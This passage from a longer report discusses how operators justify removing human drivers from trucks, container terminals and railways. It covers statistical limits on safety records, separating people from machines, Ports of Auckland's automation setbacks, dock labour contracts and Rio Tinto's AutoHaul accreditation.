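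The European rules exclude human operators from the definition of a "technical system", so the targets never applied to a driver watching the track, but they can apply to a computer that takes over the watching. No one could show that drivers make a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours. A workforce of 20,000 drivers, each driving 1,500 hours a year, would need 33 years to drive a billion hours. The company can use a less demanding target if other barriers, such as fences, compensate for it.

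### The rule of three

A company might prefer to rely on its safety record instead. If that record has no accidents, the rule of three gives the upper limit on the accident rate that the record can support.

Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). Now find the rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

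e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

After n miles with no accidents, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n per mile, because at any higher rate the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. The same formula works for hours or trips.

In recent years, large trucks in the United States have been involved in roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.5/100,000,000), or 200 million, miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse. Bot Auto's 12 tractors would take 83 years, even if each drove 200,000 miles a year. A fleet of 1,000 trucks would take only one year at that mileage, but the company would have to remove 1,000 drivers before it had the evidence.

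Even this test is lenient on the company, because motorways are safer per mile than most roads. A truck that drives only on motorways should have to beat a lower fatal crash rate, which takes more miles. But the test is still hard for a fleet to pass unless it is much safer than human drivers. A fleet just as safe as human drivers would average three fatal crashes in 200 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. After one fatal crash, a fleet would need about 320 million miles in total to pass.

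One possible benchmark for a terminal is 1 death per 100,000 workers a year, which is roughly the rate in British transport and storage and also equals the minimum endogenous mortality limit. At 2,000 hours per worker a year, that is 1 death per 200 million hours. If each machine-hour replaces an hour of one driver's work, the terminal needs 600 million machine-hours without a death to show that it meets this benchmark. Felixstowe's planned fleet of 100 automated trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to reach that total. It may be fairer to count everyone who works around the machines. With five workers per machine, the terminal would expect five times as many deaths per machine-hour, and the time needed would fall to 200 years.

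Trials are far smaller than this. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a Dutch trial in which a passenger train made 49 runs at GoA4 between Hengelo and Enschede, covering about 392 km in 9 hours 45 minutes, with a safety driver aboard. Even if nothing dangerous happened, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures would be 3/9.75, or about one every three hours. The trial was useful for checking that the whole system worked together on a real line, but it can't establish a failure rate anywhere near the European targets.

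### Why a record can't justify removal by itself

These calculations lead to an argument that many regulators accept in some form:

1. Before a company removes the operator, it should show that severe accidents will be no more frequent afterwards.
2. Severe accidents are so rare that showing this by counting them takes hundreds of millions of miles or machine-hours.
3. The company can't build up that record beforehand. Running unattended would mean removing the operator first, and if a safety driver is aboard, the record partly reflects the safety driver's work.
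4. Software and routes change over the years, so a long record partly describes a system that no longer exists.
5. Therefore a record alone can't justify removal, and most of the case has to come from design evidence, such as hazard analysis, tests of each function, deliberate fault tests and backup systems.

The Department for Transport rejects a numerical target for reasons close to the second and third premises. It expects early British deployments to be too small and too local to produce statistically significant results, and notes that collision figures arrive too late to help with the original decision.

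The first premise is the easiest to dispute. A regulator could let a company run ten trucks without proof that they are safe, because ten trucks can do only limited harm, and allow more as their safety record grows. This is sensible, but the regulator still needs some reason to believe the first ten are safe, and that reason has to come from the trucks' design.

Milburn and Erskine (2019) describe a different approach for railways, a "proven in use" safety case built from repeated observation, with a driver present during early service. They combine this with tests in extreme conditions, so even here the operating record is not the only evidence. The driver's presence is less of a problem if the company analyses every intervention and predicts what the train would have done without it, though the prediction can be wrong.

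The argument also applies much less to late adopters. A new metro can use decades of unattended running on similar metros as its reference system, an option that the first company to try something doesn't have.

The argument also does not show that design evidence is good enough. Engineers can only analyse the hazards they think of. If the record is too short and the design evidence is weak, the company should keep the operator.

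### Can minor events stand in for severe ones?

One objection is that a company need not wait for deaths, because it could measure minor crashes, which are much more common, and infer the death rate from them. If injuries are 100 times as frequent as deaths, a fleet needs only a hundredth of the exposure to show the same improvement.

The best evidence for this comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That distance is far too short to prove much about deaths at the fatality rate for trucks, but it is long enough to assess injuries. A separate study of insurance claims, using Waymo's data over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92%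 fewer for bodily injury.

Using minor accidents to predict deaths works only if minor and severe accidents have the same causes in roughly the same proportions, and automation can change those proportions. An automated truck that never gets tired or tailgates may avoid hundreds of minor collisions, yet once in 50 million miles fail to recognise an overturned trailer and hit it at full speed. Until that crash, its injury record would look very good. In addition, Waymo's results come from cars, mostly in cities, and the department warns that they may not apply to other operators.

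A severe accident can come from conditions that ordinary running doesn't test, as the crash at Urda did. The collision happened just 22 minutes after the LZB protection system failed. Years of smooth running with LZB working would have provided little evidence of what controllers and drivers would do without it.

A fleet with many minor events, such as small collisions, probably has a serious safety problem, but a fleet with few might still have one. Minor events are most informative when there is a known causal path from them to the severe accident. A terminal trying to predict deaths should therefore count late detections of people on foot before it counts scraped containers.

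### Whose risk counts

Removing drivers from dangerous vehicles protects them, but that gain can hide an increased risk to other people. Suppose a terminal expects one death among its drivers every 100 years and one among its maintenance staff every 200 years. After automation there are no drivers, but the maintenance staff now walk among machines that move by themselves, and the terminal expects one death among them every 80 years. Total expected deaths fall by a sixth, so the terminal passes the whole-system test even though the risk to maintenance staff is two and a half times what it was.

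Removing the driver from a truck protects the driver, but most people who die in American truck crashes are outside the truck. The truck has to drive at least as well as a human to avoid making those people worse off.

Testing the risk to each group or person separately reveals this problem. Under the draft British principles, automated vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The minimum endogenous mortality limit applies to each individual, so a lower risk to drivers can't offset a higher risk to a mechanic. The simplest precaution is to report the expected risk to drivers, other workers and the public separately before giving the total.

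Under the European railway method, a company that can't control a hazard itself can also transfer that job to another organisation, but only by agreement. The hazard counts as controlled only when the other organisation has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has accepted the solution. This would work well between a port and its maintenance contractor, but a trucking company has no way to ask the drivers who come up behind its stopped truck at night, so a public authority has to decide on their behalf whether the risk is acceptable.

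## Automated container terminals and the separation of people from machines

Most automated container terminals keep people out of the area where the machines move, so they don't depend on a machine recognising a person in its path. Transport & Logistics ME's *When you Consider Automation, Keep it Simple*, a paper by consultants, calls this separation "rule number 1" and reports that ECT's Delta terminals in Rotterdam have run unmanned vehicles since 1993. Complete separation is difficult because ships, refrigerated containers and broken-down machines all need people to work on them.

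### From the quay to the gate

Tiusanen and colleagues describe a terminal as a flow of containers between the quay, where cranes load and unload ships, and the landside, where trucks and trains come and go. Stacks in the middle store the containers so neither side has to wait for the other. Software called a terminal operating system assigns each container a location. A second layer, the equipment control system, coordinates the machines and handles the traffic rules and deadlocks that drivers used to sort out.

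| Stage | Usual arrangement in an automated terminal | Work that still needs hands |
|---|---|---|
| Ship to quay | A crane driver in the cab or at a desk, with parts of the cycle automated | Lashing and twist-locks |
| Quay to stack | Unattended carriers or trucks | Recovering a vehicle that breaks down |
| Within the stack | Unattended cranes or carriers | Plugging in refrigerated containers, repairs |
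| Stack to road truck | An unattended machine, often with a remote driver for the last few metres | Securing the container on the truck |
| Gate | Cameras that read truck and container numbers | Inspecting damage, sorting out wrong bookings |

Machines work unattended mostly in the middle of the terminal, where they repeat the same short trips thousands of times. At the edges they load and unload ships that shift in the water and trucks of many shapes, so a person often finishes the move by remote control from a desk. This keeps the operator out of the yard, but it makes the terminal depend on the attention of someone who may be handling several cranes, and on a network that attackers might reach.

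Lashers work on the ship, unhooking the steel rods that hold stacks of containers on deck. Twist-locks fasten a container's corners to whatever is below it. Workers on the quay usually remove them by hand while the crane holds the container, although some terminals have machines for this.

Someone has to plug in each refrigerated container when it reaches the stack and unplug it before it leaves. Maintenance also affects how often people have to enter the stack. In the consultants' experience, well-maintained automatic stacking cranes are available more than 95% of the time, while neglected ones can be out of action more than 10% of the time.

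### The fence and the interchange

At Pier 400 in Los Angeles, APM Terminals uses automated straddle carriers, tall machines that drive over a container, lift it and carry it between their wheels. Transport & Logistics ME presents the terminal as a model of strict separation between people and machines. A fence surrounds the automated area, and road trucks collect and deliver containers in an interchange area at its edge.

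In a typical interchange, the truck driver parks in a marked lane, gets out, walks to a protected spot beside the lane and presses a button. The machine can then enter the lane and load or unload the truck. The driver returns to the cab after the machine has left, so people and machines are never in the lane at the same time.

The interchange is probably the hardest part of the boundary to protect. Hundreds of visiting drivers may use it in a day, and the terminal has trained few of them. A driver who goes back for a forgotten document can end up under a moving container, so the lane also needs sensors that stop the machine if someone enters.

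### Letting someone into the automated area

Suppose a refrigerated container in the stack sends a temperature alarm and a mechanic has to go to it. Procedures differ between terminals, but a sound one would look roughly like this:

1. The mechanic tells the control room where the container is, what the job involves and who is going in.
2. The controller closes that zone in the equipment control system, which stops sending machines there.
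3. Machines already in the zone drive out or stop.
4. A separate safety circuit isolates the remaining machines, so that no order from the software can move them.
5. The gate unlocks, and each person takes a personal key from a panel beside it before going in.
6. After the job, everyone comes out and returns their key, and the controller checks the names against the original request.
7. Someone outside the zone locks the gate and resets the circuit. The controller then gives a deliberate command to restart.

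The separate circuit matters because a stopped machine may move again when it receives its next command. If the software that sends those commands is faulty, a stop command from it gives little protection to a mechanic standing in front of the wheels.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets design requirements relevant to several of these steps. Its rules on interlocked guards suit a terminal gate well. The machine must not start until the guard is closed, and opening the guard must stop it. If someone could reach the danger before the machine stops, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. If part of the interlock fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start.

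The lock is necessary because large machines take time to stop. A carrier travelling at 25 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs about seven seconds and 24 metres to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 11 metres. If the gate only sends a stop command when it opens, and the nearest lane is less than 11 metres away, someone could walk in front of a moving carrier.

Proving that everyone has left is harder than stopping the machines, because someone may still be in the zone after the gate closes. The Regulation requires either that the operator can make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents starting while somebody is there. Only if neither is possible may the designer rely on a warning signal that gives people time to get away or prevent the start.

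Cameras often can't see between rows of stacked containers, so a missing key is better evidence than camera footage that someone is still inside. The machines can't restart until every key is back in the panel. However, the keys don't account for a person who follows a colleague through the gate without taking one.

A hypothetical terminal with 20 entries a day would have 7,300 a year. If it relied on a roll call that failed once in 1,000 entries, machines could restart with someone inside about seven times a year. To reduce that to once in a century, the roll call could fail no more than once in 730,000 entries. No roll call is that reliable, so the terminal also needs a physical interlock.

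Production pressure gives staff a reason to skip safety steps, since six 20-minute visits would close a zone for a quarter of an eight-hour shift. Smaller zones reduce this pressure, as does storing refrigerated containers at the edge of the automated area, where fewer machines have to stop.

### Running without a fence

Separation is easiest to build into a new terminal. Kalmar's *Safety first in mixed-traffic operations* (2019) explains that fences and gates are hard to fit into a working terminal that has no spare land. Kalmar, which makes terminal equipment, expected ports to move first to "virtual isolation" and later to fully mixed traffic. Under virtual isolation, satellite positioning or transponders in the asphalt would keep automated machines in their own lanes, while human drivers followed ordinary road markings.

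The consultants think almost any existing terminal could still separate its traffic. Their example terminal handles the equivalent of a million 20-foot containers a year, all arriving or leaving by land. Separation would require 50 more automated trucks to carry containers to the interchange and 12 transfer cranes to load road trucks there, at a total cost of €33 million. But the consultants also assume that mixed traffic would be slower and require 18 more automated trucks at the quay. Avoiding those trucks, at €300,000 each, would save €5.4 million and reduce the net cost to €27.6 million. They expect separation to save at most €1.5 million a year in running costs, so recovering the money would take at least 18 years.

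This helps explain why a duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable doesn't automatically require a fence. At the 2003 British value of preventing a death, and with a disproportion factor of 3, separation would have to prevent roughly six deaths over the life of the equipment to justify that cost. A more recent value would lower the number. A regulator could also argue that separation is established good practice, and the port would then need a convincing reason to do something else.

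Fully separating people from machines changes what a terminal's safety case has to prove. The main claim becomes that nobody is in the automated zone while machines can move. The evidence concerns fences, locks and circuits, whose failure rates engineers can measure. The claim still holds if a carrier takes a wrong turn, provided it stays inside the fence.

With mixed traffic, the safety case has to cover the machine's driving, showing that it detects people and other vehicles in rain, glare and darkness and reacts in time. It must also include assumptions about human drivers, who may cut corners or become impatient behind a slow machine. Tiusanen and colleagues' report comes from a port project that studied about half a dozen automated carriers sharing routes with manual trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. Tiusanen and colleagues consider full automation safer, but expect small and medium-sized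 ports to need mixed traffic because of cost.

The large port of Felixstowe has chosen mixed traffic, with driverless terminal trucks working among manned ones. A port has some advantages over a trucking company because it can ban walking in truck lanes, train its own drivers and exclude anyone who ignores the rules. These measures make encounters with people and manned trucks rarer and more predictable, but the driverless trucks still have to handle those that happen.

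ISO 17757, an international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, describes an intermediate arrangement in which people and manned machines that the system monitors may work alongside autonomous ones in an operating zone with controlled access. The system would miss a visitor without a tracking device unless the machines could also detect people directly.

### Rules for employers and rules for manufacturers

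Most terminals can automate without a permit under the general workplace-safety duty, but machinery law also governs how manufacturers design the machines. In the European Union, the new Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Regulation excludes trains and vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules for road vehicles, but it would normally cover a container carrier built only for use in a yard.

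A port can count as a manufacturer under the European Union's definition, which includes anyone who makes machinery for their own use. A group of machines controlled so that they work as a whole can count as a single machine. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, advises companies to repeat the risk analysis before they add a new type of machine to an existing system. If the analysis shows new or greater hazards for the overall system, the company becomes the system's manufacturer and must meet the Regulation's requirements. A port that connects one supplier's cranes to another's carriers could therefore take on design duties it had expected the suppliers to handle.

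The Regulation also introduces a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery, which HMS Networks describes as a way for a supervisor to receive information about the machine remotely and stop it safely. A machine that nobody could monitor or stop from a distance would not comply, so automation with nobody watching is harder to achieve in a European yard. But a remote stop only helps if the supervisor notices the problem in time, which isn't possible when a person steps out two metres in front of a carrier.

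EU rules for safety functions that use artificial intelligence, such as a camera system that recognises pedestrians, are in transition. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for these systems from the AI Act into machinery law, according to EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to that law. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show compliance.

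Standards turn these general duties into requirements that engineers can test. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including automated forklifts and guided vehicles. According to Tiusanen and colleagues, the 2020 edition requires controlled access to the automated area, sets speed limits for particular operating conditions and specifies how reliable the safety functions must be. Under ISO 17757, which sets no fixed reliability levels, designers derive them from a risk assessment of the site.

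A fenced yard fits ISO 3691-4 fairly well, which gives the port clear requirements to meet. A mixed terminal is closer to a mine, so the port has to do more of the analysis itself. Tiusanen and colleagues would like ISO 17757 to give more guidance on how the access-control system should interact with the software that plans and supervises the machines' work, because both systems must register a zone as closed before anyone walks into it.

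### Auckland

Ports of Auckland, a company owned by the city council, tried to automate its Fergusson Container Terminal between 2016 and 2022. A fatal accident happened there during this period, but it involved a manually driven straddle carrier.

*WorkSafe New Zealand v Ports of Auckland Limited* (Thomas, 2020), the judgment sentencing the port, describes the death of Laboom Dyer, a 23-year-old driver. Shortly after 3:30 a.m. on 27 August 2018, Dyer was starting his fourth two-hour stint of the night when he was told to go to a different crane. He was also on his phone around that time. He began a U-turn at close to the port's 25 km/h limit, turning first to the left and then sharply to the right, and the carrier tipped over. His cab was 13 metres above the ground, and he was not wearing a seatbelt. He died of his injuries on 2 September.

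RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the manufacturer's manual set a limit of 8 km/h for driving with the wheels fully turned. The port had left this limit out of its own manual. The sideways force in a turn rises with the square of the speed, so taking the same turn at 25 km/h produces nearly ten times as much force as at 8 km/h.

Thomas found a "systemic failure to instil and maintain a culture of safety". The port had not trained drivers properly in tight turns or in responding to the tip alarm, which warned them but did not brake the machine. It did too little to enforce its rules on phones and seatbelts. It paid productivity bonuses, which Dyer regularly received despite setting off the alarm unusually often. A 2017 project had greatly reduced the number of alarms, but the port ended it, and by the night of the accident alarms had returned to their earlier level. The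 port pleaded guilty and had to pay a NZ$540,000 fine and NZ$136,000 in reparation.

An automated carrier could have prevented this death, because nobody would have been in the cab and the software could have enforced the 8 km/h limit. But an automated terminal also produces warnings that somebody has to act on, and the port's failure to keep acting on tip alarms suggests it might not have handled those warnings reliably either.

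In late November 2020, an automated carrier at Auckland's port failed to make a turn. According to RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback*, a port spokesman said the system became overloaded and the roughly 70-tonne carrier went straight ahead. It crossed a low retaining wall, hit a container and stopped. The port halted all 27 automated carriers and notified WorkSafe, the workplace regulator.

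The spokesman said that nobody had been in danger, because a geofence, a virtual boundary run by a separate and more thoroughly tested system, would stop any carrier from leaving the automated area. The argument for full separation is that a navigation fault should damage equipment without reaching people. The argument is good, but the accident may not have tested it, since nothing in the port's account suggests that the carrier reached the boundary. A geofence around the whole area would also not protect a mechanic inside it, who would need the zone to be isolated.

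The Maritime Union of New Zealand (2021), which opposed the project, described another failure. An automated carrier placed a 40-foot refrigerated container on top of a 20-foot one, where the weight of the refrigeration motor kept it balanced. The carrier then put another 40-foot container on top, and the stack tipped over and jammed under the machine's lifting frame. In the union's account, the machine carried out an instruction that a driver would probably have questioned.

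On 17 June 2021, a software fault caused a container on an automated carrier to hit a stacked one. Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* reports that the port credited the geofence with protecting people, as it had seven months earlier, but this time also said that a repeat could pose a risk and suspended automated operations.

The port abandoned the project in June 2022. "We just couldn't make it work," its chief executive, Roger Gray, said in 1News' *$65m down the drain as Auckland Port ditches automation project* (2022). Its chair, Jan Dawson, told Newstalk ZB that the system was not performing as expected and that the port had no confidence in the timeline or final cost. According to ChannelLife, the port expected to write off about NZ$65 million, mainly for the automation software and guidance system, while keeping the new wharf and cranes.

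An independent review criticised the management and governance of the Ports of Auckland automation project. RNZ's *Ports of Auckland automation project review finds poor management* says the review found too little input from senior managers and a poor working culture. The review called the decision to end the project "understandable" but did not judge whether it was correct. Forkliftaction's *Lessons from automation failure* reports that former directors still thought the port should have continued the project.

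The port said it ended the project because of performance, time and cost, so the decision is little evidence of whether automated carriers are more dangerous than manned ones. Automated straddle carriers would not have prevented two other deaths at the port. In 2020 a crane lifting two containers accidentally picked up a third, which fell on a lasher helping to unload the ship, according to a case summary from the District Court of New Zealand (2025). In April 2022 a container that a crane was lowering crushed a stevedore aboard another ship, the Transport Accident Investigation Commission found. Both workers needed to be separated from a suspended load, which the port could have arranged with or without automation.

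### Dock labour contracts

Employers that want to remove operators from terminals on the US East and Gulf coasts also have to deal with a union contract. The *Master Contract* is between the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents employers, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). It runs until 30 September 2030, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it, according to Fortune (2025).

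The contract bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, defining "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". This still allows machines that do most of a move themselves and have a person complete it. The contract also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. Yard cranes may be remotely operated, but new ones must give an ILA operator control of the container's vertical and horizontal movement. A terminal needs at least one operator for each of these cranes while it is serving ships and road trucks at once. This requirement removes much of the saving from having one person supervise many machines, but it also prevents employers from giving an operator more cranes than one person can properly watch.

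Before buying new technology, employers must notify the union, whose members work near the machines, and describe the effects on safety, productivity and staffing. The local parties then have 120 days to negotiate. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and finally to binding arbitration. Employers don't have to prove that the technology is safe, as they would in a safety case.

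The ILA argued mainly about jobs. When it stopped negotiations in November 2024, it objected that semi-automated equipment would "eliminate jobs" (Angell, *Zero automation tolerance*, 2024). An appendix to the contract comes closer to a safety argument, claiming that skilled operators, helped by cameras, position sensors and obstacle detection, can handle containers two inches apart as precisely as automated cranes can. This supports keeping a person at the controls, but that person could work from outside the yard.

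The employers' group USMX (2025) claimed the agreement would help create "modern and safe working conditions". The most plausible safety gain comes from remote yard cranes, since drivers no longer have to cross the yard and climb into them. However, an employers' representative quoted in Lloyd's List recommended remote operation because it saves time at shift changes, and called the overall deal a "trade off with labour".

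The contract also preserves some of the work that brings people into the yard. ILA members keep the right to plug and unplug refrigerated containers and to repair the equipment they have traditionally maintained, even if its power source changes. A terminal can redesign these jobs to keep workers away from moving machines, but it can't simply replace the workers. If an audit finds that a terminal has introduced technology in breach of the rules, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund for dockworkers. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union can withhold labour.

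## Driverless railways and approval before operation

An Australian railway needs a safety regulator's approval before it can run driverless trains, whereas a port can usually start running automated machines without it. Under the Rail Safety National Law, running trains is an offence unless the company is accredited, has an exemption or works on behalf of an accredited operator. The regulator, ONRSR, therefore has to decide whether to allow driverless operation before it begins, when there is little or no record of how the trains run without a driver.

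### What accreditation covers

Accreditation is a judgement about an operator's ability to manage risk, so another company that bought identical equipment would have to prove its own competence. According to ONRSR's *Notifications of change versus variations of accreditation*, the operator must describe the scope and nature of the operations it wants to run and satisfy ONRSR that it has effective control and management of them. The notice of accreditation then states what the operator may do, how, and under what conditions.

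The operator, not the regulator, remains responsible for safety after accreditation. ONRSR's *Rail Safety Report 2017–2018* notes that section 52 of the law still requires the operator to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable. The operator finds the hazards and chooses the safeguards, and ONRSR judges whether the operator can manage those hazards. On a complicated project, an independent safety assessor also checks the engineering evidence and gives an opinion on whether the system is safe. "Independent" presumably means independent of the designers, since the railway's own project may employ the assessor.

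An accredited operator needs fresh approval, called a variation, when it changes the scope or nature of its operations. For smaller changes it only has to notify ONRSR.

| Change | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Moving to a different grade of automation | Apply for a variation |
| Replacing trackside signals with signalling in the cab | Apply for a variation |
| Introducing battery or hydrogen trains | Apply for a variation |
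| Altering a safety-critical part of existing trains | Notify ONRSR at least 28 days ahead |
| Inspecting track or trains more or less often | Notify ONRSR at least 28 days ahead |

ONRSR assesses a variation in the same way as a new accreditation, according to ONRSR's *Variation of accreditation*. For a notification, it mainly checks that the change fits the existing accreditation and creates no immediate risk. Removing the driver therefore gets a full assessment, while later changes that could matter nearly as much may get a lighter check. Suppose a railway cut its track patrols two years after removing its drivers. The patrols would by then be catching some of the problems that drivers used to notice, yet the cut would normally need only a notification. ONRSR can still object, and its audits may catch a problem, but accreditation controls the removal of drivers better than it controls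 the gradual changes that follow.

### AutoHaul, from attended to empty

In May 2018 ONRSR gave this kind of approval to AutoHaul, the system that runs Rio Tinto's iron ore trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The railway had about 200 locomotives and more than 1,700 km of track linking 16 mines to four port terminals, according to Rio Tinto (2018). Each loaded train was about 2.4 km long and weighed 35,500 tonnes. Doggett (2018), ONRSR's head of national operations, wrote in the presentation *Regulator approval process for autonomous heavy haul freight trains in Australia* that running one without a driver "in a non-enclosed corridor certainly tests the concept".

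Rio Tinto did much of the work before it took drivers out of the cab. Jackson, who interviewed the company's Shaun Robertson for *Railway Gazette International* in 2019, describes early studies in 2006–07 and a trial on one line. The company fitted its trains with electronically controlled brakes in 2013–14. From 2014 it installed the European Train Control System, which uses radio to send each train a movement authority, a permission that sets how far it may go. Rio Tinto laid the new signalling over the old, and drivers could return to the old system with a switch in the cab.

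The onboard equipment had four modes, which match the steps of the accreditation strategy Doggett lists. In passive mode, the driver drove as before, using the new signalling. In driver assist, the computer advised the driver on efficient driving. In attended mode, the computer drove and the driver supervised. The fourth mode was driverless. ONRSR also widened its permission gradually, from a single movement in a yard to a series of journeys in controlled conditions, and then to full approval with conditions.

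- **Early 2017:** Trains began driving themselves with a driver aboard.
- **July 2017:** ONRSR approved a driverless test, as ONRSR's *Annual Report 2017–2018* records.
- **October 2017:** A train ran almost 100 km from Wombat Junction to Paraburdoo with nobody aboard, according to RailTech's *Rio Tinto gains accreditation for autonomous train operations*.
- **May 2018:** ONRSR varied the accreditation to allow driverless trains.
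- **10 July 2018:** The first driverless train after the approval ran from Tom Price to Cape Lambert.
- **February 2019:** 51 of the 57 trainsets were running unattended.

When ONRSR gave its approval, the trains were covering about 65% of their kilometres in autonomous mode, but drivers were still aboard to intervene. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* notes that the company had reported only one run without anyone on the train.

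ONRSR can't have approved AutoHaul on the basis of its unattended record, because there was hardly any. By the rule of three, 100 km without a dangerous failure only rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate worse than one every 33 km. AutoHaul's more than 3 million km in autonomous mode were far better evidence, but they partly reflected the work of the drivers.

ONRSR looked at design and competence. Its specialists examined equipment in the field, attended trials, visited the laboratory where engineers tested the signalling software and reviewed the controls for each risk. They also dealt with the independent safety assessor. Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, describes experts in France, Italy, England and Australia whose job was to sign off the system's safety. In National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, he calls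 getting ONRSR's agreement "one of the biggest challenges". Rio Tinto took ONRSR staff on test runs during development, so they knew the system before they had to decide. However, regulators who follow a project for years may find it harder to refuse approval at the end.

Doggett reports "robust internal debates" at ONRSR about the step from attended to driverless trains. No heavy freight railway had taken that step before, so ONRSR had trouble deciding which safety standards were suitable and how much technical detail to examine. It also considered whether Rio Tinto's staff would know how to maintain the system after the suppliers left, which is central to what accreditation attests. Costa says the project produced more than 1,000 documents to prepare staff, and Rio Tinto took drivers, controllers and maintenance workers off their normal duties to test procedures and train their colleagues.

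In 2019 the company's drivers still ran trains at the ports and coastal yards, took them through the loading stations at two mines and drove the extra locomotives that push trains up steep grades. Six trainsets stayed manual because their wagons had too few years left to justify the conversion. At the start of a trunk journey, a driver prepared the train, set it to automatic, climbed down and enabled the automatic system with a switch on the outside. Blue lights on the roof showed that the train was running automatically, and lights by the steps showed ground staff whether they could safely board.

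### Level crossings and the other hazards

The public can drive across Rio Tinto's railway. Hughes (2022), in *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety*, a presentation by one of the company's engineers, counts 47 active crossings on the automated part of the network. An active crossing has lights or barriers that warn of a train. (The National Rail Skills Hub article gives 42 public crossings, perhaps because the two counts come from different dates or use different definitions.)

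A driver who saw a car stuck on the rails would brake and sound the horn, but Hughes says this rarely worked. A loaded train needs more than 700 metres to stop. At 70 km/h, for example, it would cover that distance in 36 seconds, so a driver could do little about a car that appeared less than 36 seconds ahead of the train. The ATSB's *Review of level crossing collisions involving trains and heavy road vehicles*, a study of 49 Australian collisions by the national transport investigator, found that the horn failed to alert the road driver in at least 25 of them.

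Rio Tinto had a duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, so it was not enough for the new system to be as good as a driver. At the crossings, the company could have met that lower standard without doing much. Hughes reasons that a company making such a massive investment had to do something to lower the risk.

Rio Tinto put laser scanners at the active crossings. If a scanner detects an obstruction, the signalling shortens the approaching train's movement authority so that the train stops before the crossing. The main weakness of a detector on the train is its limited range, but a scanner at the crossing can detect a stalled truck while the train is still several kilometres away. Cameras also switch on as a train approaches, so controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km away, can see the crossing.

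In one case a truck stayed on a crossing too long and the train stopped about 55 metres short. In another, someone drove around the barriers and the system applied the emergency brakes. Hughes claims "no true success" for the scanners, because Rio Tinto had been lucky enough never to need them to prevent a collision. The scanners also can't prevent a collision when a vehicle enters the crossing at the same moment as the train. This risk also existed when trains had drivers.

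The lights and barriers at crossings can fail too. Rio Tinto monitors them remotely, checking how long the barriers take to move and how much warning road users get. When damage disabled one channel of flashing lights, the system detected the fault and stopped a train before it reached the crossing. Remote monitoring is probably better than relying on a driver, who might not see that the lights are out until it is too late to stop.

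Another 61 crossings, for farms and utilities, are closed to the public and have gates but no automatic warnings. Rio Tinto trained the people who use them in new procedures. The safety case for these crossings depends much more on people following instructions.

Removing the driver also meant that a collision might go unnoticed, because a train of this size could hit a car in remote country without derailing. Rio Tinto fitted every locomotive with an impact detector and a video recorder, so that a controller can check the footage before deciding whether the train may continue. Jackson and Doggett describe several other driver's tasks that had to be done another way.

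| Hazard | With a driver | With AutoHaul |
|---|---|---|
| Overheated axle bearing | Driver responded to a trackside alarm | Train slows to 40 km/h until the next set stopping point |
| Equipment dragging under the train | Driver responded to a trackside alarm | Train stops automatically |
| Workers on the track | Electronic protection, with a driver who might also see them | Electronic protection built into train control, with satellite tracking as a second check |
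| Fault on the main line | Driver checked and repaired what they could | Response teams travel to the train |

The impact detector records a collision but doesn't prevent one. In 2022 Hughes described cameras that recognise people and vehicles ahead of the train as a possible future addition to AutoHaul, so the 2018 approval can't have depended on them. Away from the crossings, the argument for approval relied heavily on few people being there and on a driver seldom being able to stop in time anyway.

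Robertson told Jackson that the biggest single safety improvement was that train drivers no longer had to travel long distances by car to remote crew-change points, so fewer of them were at risk on the roads. This benefit is plausible and important, but it protects the drivers and does nothing for motorists at level crossings.

### Metros and closed track

Metro operators can more easily argue that driverless trains are safe, because they can keep almost everyone off the track. Passengers are most exposed on the platform, where they stand a step away from the rails and may get caught as the train leaves.

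Under the Office of Rail and Road's principles, an unattended train at a platform without doors may not leave until detectors have confirmed that the track ahead and the entire gap between train and platform are clear. With platform doors, the detectors only have to check the track ahead and the narrow space between the doors and the train, but the doors must also be closed and locked before the train can move. Like the fence around an automated container stack, the doors keep people away from moving vehicles. Passengers can't fall in front of an arriving train unless they get past the doors, so the safety case depends less on detecting a person on the rails and braking in time.

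Platform doors and signalling for driverless trains are easiest to include when a line is built. Paris built Line 14, which opened in 1998, for unattended trains with platform doors. Line 1 dates from 1900, and its operator, RATP, had to convert it while it carried passengers. RATP added platform doors to the old stations, then introduced automated trains in November 2011 and ran them alongside trains with drivers until the conversion finished in December 2012. The signalling had to keep trains of both kinds apart, and every train had to stop in line with the new doors. Installing the doors first helped the safety argument, because they were already protecting passengers before the last drivers left.

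Vienna plans to run its U1 to U5 lines unattended by 2050. Senk lists platform doors, new trains and new signalling among the things to deliver and test. The control centre must also control access to the track during maintenance, because workers still need to enter areas closed to the public.

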